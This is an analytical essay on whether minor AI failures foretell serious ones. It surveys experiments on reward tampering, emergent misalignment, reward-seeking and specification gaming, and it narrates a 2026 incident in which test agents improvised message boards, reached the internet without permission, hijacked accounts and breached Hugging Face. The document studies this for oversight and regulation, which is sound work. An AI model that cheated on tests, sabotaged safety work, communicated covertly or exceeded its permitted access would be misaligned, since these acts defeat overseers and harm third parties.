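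Stealing €5 is much less serious than robbery, and the evidence on policing is weaker. Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe found that reports of major crime fell when New York's police sharply reduced minor enforcement for several weeks in late 2014 and early 2015. In 2015, Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 30 tests of policing disorder and found that it reduced crime modestly overall. The benefit came mostly from working with residents to fix particular problems, while aggressive enforcement against individuals had no significant effect. So even if small disorders lead to larger ones, punishing every small offence may not be the way to prevent the larger ones.

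### One dangerous system in a hundred

Suppose one AI system in 100 is dangerous, and 90% of dangerous systems show a certain minor failure. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 90 of those show the failure.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI systems are dangerous, and 90 of those 100 show a particular minor failure. If 60% of the 9,900 safe systems (5,940) show it too, only 90 of the 6,030 systems with the failure are dangerous, so seeing it raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 1.5%. If only 10% of the safe systems (990) show it, 90 of the 1,080 systems with the failure are dangerous, or about 8%.

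An inspector who picks systems at random has to examine 100, on average, to find a dangerous one. She would need to examine 67 if she chose only systems with the common failure, and 12 if she chose only those with the rarer failure. Most systems with the rarer failure would still be safe, so a sign this reliable can justify a closer look but hardly a ban.

Finding a sign that fewer safe systems show would help more than finding one that a larger share of dangerous systems show. If all dangerous systems had the rarer failure, instead of 90%, the probability that a system with that failure is dangerous would rise only from 8.3% to 9.2%. If 5% of safe systems had it, instead of 10%, the probability would rise to 15%.

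Two small failures can be far more informative than one. If a system shows two such failures, independent of each other and each with the 90% and 10% rates, the probability that it is dangerous reaches 45%. But if both come from one harmless habit, such as a tendency to write cheerful summaries, the second adds almost no information.

Researchers can count how often ordinary AI models flatter people or misreport their work, but they have no large collection of models known to be dangerous, so the 90% figure is a guess. Flattery is probably too common to identify a dangerous model, although an unusual amount or kind of it might.

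### The tests a precursor must pass

A minor failure is a credible precursor only if it has something in common with the disaster, such as a cause or a failed safeguard. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island shared a sticking valve and the same mistake by operators. In one of Manuele's cases, the safeguards failed: a company let its gas alarms decay, and supervisors allowed workers to enter an enclosed area without testing the air. Earlier entries without a test were safe because there was no gas, but they revealed the same lack of safeguards that eventually led to a death.

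The safeguard matters for AI because it can be judged without a theory of what goes on inside a model. If a coding agent's false report gets past a company's reviewers, they might miss deliberate sabotage too, even if the agent was only careless. The false report is then better evidence about the reviewers than about the agent. Experiments on training can help answer the separate question of whether the false report and sabotage share a cause.

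To be a useful warning, a small failure must also be rare in safe systems, or become rare when described more narrowly. Before the Challenger disaster, several shuttle flights landed safely despite damage to their O-rings, but damage combined with cold was a much stronger warning. Similarly, false test reports may be too common among safe AI agents to be a useful warning, but deleting the log that contradicts the report might be rare enough to be one.

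Finally, the warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. NASA had more than four years after the first damaged ring, and the nuclear industry had 18 months after Davis-Besse. Coding agents already misreport their work, and if that warns of more serious failures, the warning is early enough. But a more capable model might make fewer careless mistakes and hide deliberate misbehavior better, in which case small failures would become rarer as the danger grew.

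## Does training that rewards minor misbehaviour produce serious misbehaviour?

Researchers can test escalation in AI more directly than in mines or aircraft. They can train one copy of a model to misbehave in a small way and another to behave well, then compare the two in new situations. Since 2024, such experiments have shown that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests or give bad advice may also deceive people or sabotage their work. But the effect varies widely between models, sometimes does not appear, and can depend on whether a single sentence tells the model that cheating is allowed.

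### From flattery to rewriting the reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published the first well-known experiment of this kind, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in 2024. They gave a language model a series of tasks in which it could earn a high score by misbehaving, and the misbehaviour became worse from one task to the next:

- agreeing with a user's political opinions;
- giving high marks to the bad poems of a user who will be upset by low ones;
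- reporting that a checklist of preparations is complete when some items are not;
- editing the program that calculates the model's own reward.

The researchers trained the model on all of these except the last, which they used only as a test. The trained model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also altered a check that would have exposed the change. A comparison model without this training never tampered in 100,000 attempts. At a rate of 0.14%, it would have done so nearly 140 times, so chance cannot explain the difference.

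Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to handle the early tasks honestly. It tampered less often but did not stop. This partly supports escalation, because correcting the minor failure made the serious one rarer. It also means that a model can stop flattering people but keep worse behaviour it learned during training.

The result has proved hard to repeat on a smaller model. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) put GPT‑4o mini through nearly the same tasks three times. With the standard training method, it never tampered with its reward. In two of the three runs it did not get past flattery, because it produced fewer than ten examples of the next misbehaviour, too few to train on. When the researchers collected examples by letting the model see its score, reflect and try again, it tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely.

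McKee-Reid and colleagues also found that a model need not learn flattery first. They gave four OpenAI models one of the checklist tasks with no special training at all, again letting them see their scores and retry. On a single attempt, the models almost never falsified the checklist. After several attempts, the rate rose to as much as 97% for some of the more capable ones. A developer who had removed every trace of flattery could still have met this behaviour. (Reflection alone did not lead GPT‑4o or GPT‑4o mini to tamper with the reward.)

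### Bad code and bad car advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a larger effect from much narrower training. They fine-tuned GPT‑4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT‑4o and a copy fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

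Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT‑4o write questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each subject and type of answer. The copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on wrong answers in any of the subjects became misaligned. One copy fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

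Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misaligned replies than training on absurd ones. This is a problem for a regulator who ranks failures by how bad they look. However, the gap may partly reflect the scoring, because models trained on absurd answers were more likely to give satirical replies, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

Mia Taylor and colleagues used still milder misbehaviour in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained GPT‑4.1 on about a thousand examples of a model exploiting a flawed scoring rule on a small, harmless task, for instance by stuffing a text with the words a grader was counting. GPT‑4.1 then exploited scoring rules in new tasks. It also sometimes fantasised about becoming a dictator or tried to avoid shutdown, whereas a copy trained on honest answers to the same requests did neither.

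*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Other researchers had reported that a little good training quickly cures a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 good examples. But in Rao and colleagues' experiments, most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers, so such cures may be less reliable than they look.

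A single misalignment rate also doesn't show how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, on 13 sets of training examples with matched harmless sets for comparison, and found that two models with the same rate sometimes misbehaved in quite different ways. A model that says alarming things about ruling the world could therefore get the same score as one that lies to its user, though the two would worry a regulator for different reasons.

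### A villain the model already knows

The most developed explanation for emergent misalignment is that models learn from text containing swindlers, bullies and film villains, and must be able to write as they do in order to predict that text well. Suppose a developer then trains the model to give bad advice about brakes. The model could learn thousands of separate falsehoods about cars, but a smaller change would be to write more like a character who gives bad advice. That character also has opinions about money, women and world government, so the model's answers on those subjects would change too.

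Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT‑4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable idea. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then artificially strengthened each one and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

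The most influential feature was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT‑4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change as a result. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes revealed the misalignment before tests of the model's answers did.

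Wang and colleagues saw something similar in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores, never examples of bad behaviour, but it still became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes adopted what it called a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to their likely origins. Working with four open models, they could raise the misalignment rates of aligned ones to as much as 62% by strengthening a single feature. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity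 before the narrow training partly predicts how it will answer particular questions afterwards. Both findings suggest that the training strengthens something already present rather than creating it.

If this is right, minor and serious failures share a cause, though some minor failures might not activate it. Unlike wrong medical advice, a cheerful compliment about someone's kitchen does not resemble what a villain would say.

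### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point than training a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers. Companies do not build products that way, but reward hacking arises in ordinary reinforcement learning whenever a grader has a flaw. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in November 2025, using coding tasks from the company's real training. They first taught the model some ways to pass the tests without solving the problems, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on documents about them. The model then learned to use these methods during reinforcement learning.

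Around the time the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on every measure of misalignment, though nobody had trained it in the behaviours being tested. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project to help detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in chat-like conversations but left much of the misalignment in agentic tasks, where a model acts by itself, so a regulator who tested it only through chat would probably have passed it.

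Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors, so that cheating was the easy way to score well. As a control, they trained other copies on the same problems with the loopholes closed. In one of several tests for misalignment, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that the firm would expand its AI programme if one more human manager broke the rules, which gave it a reason to invent an offence. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did.

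The UK's AI Security Institute got more mixed results when it repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, March 2026). The table gives the share of misaligned responses for the two models that learned to cheat after reading documents about cheating. Each model's two training runs differed only in their random starting point.

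| Model and run | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitoring system | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

The models rarely said anything sinister, but some of them often framed a colleague. The rate varied between runs, from 39% to 65% for the smaller model. Cheating may not explain all of that model's misalignment, because a copy trained the same way with the loopholes closed also became slightly misaligned. In another version of the experiment, the largest model learned to cheat, but its overall misalignment fell.

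There are also null results. In a test in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a model that learned reward hacking on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often. Those two behaviours matter more to a regulator worried about grave harm than whether the model recommends crimes such as bank robbery. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports none of the kinds of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic saw, but its models rarely succeeded in cheating, so they had little chance to learn from it.

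Golechha and colleagues guess at why Anthropic found a stronger effect. Their tasks allowed only three kinds of cheating, which a model could memorise without forming a general habit. Weaker models may also not associate cheating with immorality, or may lack a firm sense of identity. If these guesses are right, results from small open models understate the danger in larger ones. But nobody has shown that they are right, and it would be unwise to explain away every null result this way.

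### The same cheating, with permission

Some of these experiments suggest that a model learns as much from the meaning of an act as from the act itself. Betley and colleagues trained one copy of GPT‑4o on insecure code that users said they needed for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but this copy did not become misaligned.

Developers can use the same effect on purpose by telling a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, a model with such a prompt still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment was 75–90% lower. Jose and Stastny confirmed this with a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

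A likely explanation is that training changes what a model infers about itself. Golechha and colleagues describe the harmful inference as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the model is told that the behaviour is permitted, it has no reason to see the behaviour as bad, or to conclude that it is a bad model. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker does not usually conclude that they are a liar, because bluffing is part of the game.

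Inoculation prompting did not clearly work for Golechha and colleagues. Their one test used the 7‑billion-parameter model, and two of the misalignment measures were highest in runs with inoculation prompts. The small model may not have treated cheating as wrong, in which case permission to cheat would not have helped.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when a critic argued against it. But once it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the association they were meant to break. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor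 guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

This complicates the use of minor failures as a warning. Jose and Stastny's models cheated at nearly the same rate with and without permission, but only those without permission became more misaligned. An inspector who counted cases of cheating could not have told the two groups apart. She would need to know how the developer had trained each model, which users never see and companies rarely publish. Models given permission still cheated, so a customer using one could get code that passes its tests but does not work.

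### Working for the grader

A model might also learn from many small successes that it helps to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a model that tries to follow its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

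Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewards from what the developers want by changing what a model believed about each. They trained two copies of the model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model cares about what its developers want, the first copy should keep its promise at least as often as the second.

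They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and dishonest otherwise. Its good behaviour would reassure an evaluator as long as the model expected its honesty to be graded. OpenAI did not release these versions, and its usual safety training might have changed the result.

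Training a model to cheat seems to make it cater more to what it thinks its grader likes. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt‑oss‑120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. They measured how much the grader's supposed taste in coding style, a trivial matter, changed the model's code. The shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Similar training had a much smaller effect on a second model, Kimi K2.5, and Redwood also thought that this model had not picked up the habit of cheating as fully.

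In their summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues warn that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeker may never cheat if it thinks honest work scores best.

If a model seeks reward, its flattery and false test reports would have the same cause, since both can win approval. Both would also be hard to correct. If a developer penalises flattery, the model may learn only that this grader marks it down. It would then score better on the next sycophancy test while still seeking reward.

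Reinforcement learning appears to make at least the minor failures more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a customer service bot had to send every customer a link for rating its work, but it could raise its rating by leaving out the link for angry customers. In another, the bot could reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale.

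One study compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more training in reasoning, mostly through reinforcement learning. The second model gamed the task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The average rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on other tasks.

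This is evidence that the training increases minor misbehaviour on tasks unlike those used in training, but not that it leads to more serious misbehaviour. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because a few of the original models struggled too much with the harder tasks to have been able to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also do not know whether the models were rewarded for cheating during training, or whether reasoning training in general encourages cheating.

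### How a trait spreads without its own reward

A harmful trait can become more common even if no grader rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency depends on the trait's covariance with the reward, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to score above average.

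Suppose that half of a coding agent's answers earn a reward. An unfounded boast that everything works appears in 60% of the rewarded answers and 30% of the others, or 45% of all answers. If training then raises the share of rewarded answers from 50% to 80%, and the rate of boasting within each group stays the same, the boast will appear in 54% of all answers (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3). The grader ignores boasting, which spreads only because it tends to accompany good work. In the paper's simulations, traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common, and those that were negatively correlated with it became rarer.

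Developers may therefore be able to predict which minor failures will grow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with the advantage that the reward gives it. The developers fitted a similar equation on one training run, and it predicted the gains in reward fairly well across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that when a model's training before reinforcement learning included a few examples of cheating, the cheating grew rapidly once reinforcement learning began and carried over to kinds of task that the model had not practised. The experiment shows that cheating can become more frequent, which is a weaker result than showing that it can lead to sabotage.

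Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research extended this approach in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026). Their mathematical framework splits the change in a trait into the separate training pressures behind it. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a simple mathematical model.

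An invented example shows why variety in tasks could matter. A model starts with a trick that works in one kind of task and a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, which works in all of them. The trick has a weight of 10 and the general strategy a weight of 0.01. Each time a strategy succeeds, its weight grows by 1%.

With 1,000 rounds of training on a single kind of task, both strategies grow by the same factor, so the trick remains 1,000 times as strong as the general strategy. If the 1,000 rounds are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gains from only 100 rounds and its weight rises from 10 to 27. The general strategy gains from all 1,000, and its weight rises from 0.01 to about 210, almost eight times that of any trick.

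Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so the pressure it creates is unlikely to go away. But the prediction is about which strategy training favours if a model can please the grader dishonestly. Better graders would reduce the reward for this, though they would not distinguish an honest model from one that behaves honestly because it expects to be graded.

### Flattery is the weakest case

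Most of this evidence concerns cheating. Denison and colleagues started by rewarding sycophancy, but their model also learned to falsify checklists before it tampered with its reward, so sycophancy alone may not have caused the tampering. They also rewarded misbehaviour in every task, whereas ordinary training mixes a little misbehaviour with much more honest work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, whether misalignment appeared depended on how much of the training material was wrong. None of these experiments trained a model in everyday, subtle manipulation, such as playing on a user's guilt to prolong a conversation, and then tested it for sabotage.

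A small piece of evidence suggests that flattery and reward-seeking can occur separately. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt‑oss‑120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it had learned to please, so the one trained to please users did not put the grader first. However, the copies learned from examples rather than rewards, so the result does not show that ordinary training keeps the two habits separate.

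The proposed mechanisms also have different implications for flattery. If misalignment spreads through a villainous persona, training a model to flatter is unlikely to spread it, because a flattering assistant is warm and overgenerous. If it spreads because the model concludes that it is itself bad, flattery is probably less dangerous than cheating, since most people regard a kind exaggeration as a minor fault at worst. Flattery is more worrying if misalignment spreads through reward-seeking, because a model that earns high ratings by telling people what they like to hear is practising reward-seeking.

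The rates also need careful reading, because researchers built tempting opportunities to misbehave, and nobody knows how often similar ones arise in ordinary work. A model that tampered with its reward in 0.14% of attempts would do so 1,400 times a day only if it had a million such opportunities daily. Many of the models were also far less capable than those now on sale. Anthropic's experiment and the one on o3 came closest to real training, and both found strong effects, but each depended on a company's private systems, which outsiders could not examine.

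A developer could test whether rewarding flattery leads to serious misbehaviour by adapting the experiments on cheating. It would train two copies of a capable model on ordinary human ratings, remove the reward for flattery from one, and test both for deception and sabotage in agentic tasks. If the copy still rewarded for flattery behaved worse, regulators would have reason to treat flattery as a precursor to serious misbehaviour. If the two behaved alike, the case for policing flattery would rest on the harm it does to users.

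## Did smaller failures precede the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Since May, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes and getting onto the internet without permission, and some OpenAI staff had noticed. These smaller failures preceded the intrusion, but it is less clear whether anyone could have recognised them as a warning at the time. Most of what is known about them comes from OpenAI.

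### Hacking another company to pass a test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that measures how well models can attack software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had blocked their access to the internet. It had also left out some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

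OpenAI agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its own network.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety laboratory Redwood Research examined the attack for OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but most joined anyway. A few refused,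 including one quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that called the attack "clearly unethical".

### From a missing file to a crashed server

The earliest signs appeared during ordinary office and research tasks. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package server, an internal service that supplied agents with software. It failed, but accidentally left a file on the server.

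Four days later another agent needed a missing file about proteins. It reasoned that other agents might have it, and left a note on the package server asking for it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get online, left notes for one another, and used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Nothing |
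| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and created pages on Hugging Face with strangers' logins | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said how the team classed it |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
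| 4–6 July | Used the package server so heavily that it crashed | A monitoring system, then security staff | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and withdrew the agents' logins |

The people who investigated the June alert knew that agents were using the server as a message board, as did the team that had seen it in May. But the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the crash as a security problem, closed the route the agents had used to gain control, and told the software's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the messages.

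OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and started a new message board that day. The repair had closed one route to the internet, but agents with impossible tasks still had the same reason to look for another.

### What outsiders found in September

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found more activity from 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses nearly two months before the intrusion. 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026) adds that the agents hijacked two accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers.

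OpenAI's August report had mentioned only that an agent used one exposed login on 13 May to look for a file. OpenAI replied that the report had already disclosed that event, and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Nobody has found evidence that the probing succeeded, and neither the researchers nor OpenAI found that it was part of the July attack.

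Wiedermann-Moeller thinks OpenAI could have prevented the larger incident if it had noticed this behaviour in May. In Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calls the behaviour a clear warning sign. That may be right, but OpenAI apparently did not notice it and so could not act on it.

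Researchers say the agents had also flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with 2,000 packages in May and tried to steal access keys (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign. People cited by 凤凰网 say OpenAI employees did not realise that their own AI was responsible until the Nightingale Collective found the activity.

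The known history has grown with each disclosure. When OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, the public knew only about the attack on Hugging Face. In early August the company's researchers described the earlier breach of OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, as Wijk and colleagues note. The technical report then gave dates and details, and outsiders added more in September. Other early signs may still be undiscovered.

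### Did anyone have to report the signs?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models were both in force that summer. Neither clearly required OpenAI to report any of the events before July's attack.

Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the categories that California defines as critical safety incidents. The remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, applies only if the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The on-call staff who let the June run continue evidently had not concluded that it showed such a risk. A crashed internal server also doesn't meet the EU's definition of a serious incident.

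New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. The earlier text of New York's law, which covered failed safeguards that showed an increased risk, might have applied to the June event if it had been in force. The July intrusion came closer to being covered by the laws of the time because the agents took another company's private data, but the damage was far below California's threshold of $1 billion.

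### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. The agents were supposed to show that they could exploit a flaw, but many looked for a way to cheat instead.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, which helps with hard tasks but is dangerous when the only remaining options are forbidden.

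The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaws, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully just by handing them in.

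OpenAI also reviewed the main model's training and found that it had rewarded smaller versions of the same behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

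The overall rate of unauthorised communication, by contrast, stayed roughly constant during training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Counting cases without grading their severity would not have shown this increase.

The message boards are real-world evidence for escalation. The agents that rebuilt the board in July came from a model that was in training while the first board existed. OpenAI thinks training reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate, and probably made the July board a more obvious idea.

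But OpenAI has no twin of this model that went through the same training without those rewards, so it cannot measure how much they contributed. The model was also becoming more capable, which could explain some of the rise in elaborate cheating. (OpenAI improved its monitor using what it had learned from the incident. This would help it find more cases throughout training, but would not by itself produce a rise.)

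### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This is unusually good access, but we can learn little from it about the earlier signs.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the events in May, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators saw one transcript from June, in which an agent that gained administrator control also discovered a message board. The transcript supports part of OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack. For the rest, outsiders rely on the company and on traces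 the agents left on public websites.

The investigators could not run the main model to see how it behaved under other conditions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and removed some details of how the model was trained.

The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand. The main story is probably accurate, since the messages, transcripts and damage at Hugging Face are consistent with each other, but individual anecdotes are less certain.

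### Were the early signs precursors?

The early failures clearly resembled the July attack, as a precursor must. In both, agents whose tasks were blocked looked for forbidden help, used the package server to communicate and reach the internet, and tried other people's logins at Hugging Face. The resemblance is at least as close as the one between the stuck valves at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

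The signs also came early enough to be useful. OpenAI's internal team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access about six and a half weeks before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The June alert came two weeks before, and the server crash a week before. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the run, and the earlier signs gave the company much more.

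It is harder to tell whether the signs were rare among systems that never did serious harm. Cheating in general is common, since OpenAI says all current frontier models do it, mostly in simple ways such as finding answers on public websites. OpenAI found improvised communication, a narrower sign, only in rare cases. But those cases involved several models, and OpenAI has not shown that the other models went on to attack anyone.

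Administrator control of a company's server is presumably much rarer. A nuclear regulator would ask how many safeguards remained between that event and an accident. By late June, agents in different experiments had, between them, already reached the internet, taken over an internal server and used strangers' accounts at Hugging Face. Few safeguards remained, so the June event deserved a high score even though it had harmed nobody outside the company.

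### Hindsight, bad security and flattery

The warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight, but the staff on call in June saw agents behaving strangely in a hacking test, where strange behaviour is normal. Suppose a company gets 300 such alerts a year and one of them precedes an intrusion. Someone who always let the run continue would be right 299 times. Stopping every run would still be worthwhile if one intrusion did more harm than 300 interruptions, but to judge that, the staff would need to know the real numbers, which nobody has published.

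OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in its summary the same day that they "should" have. It has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the June run continue.

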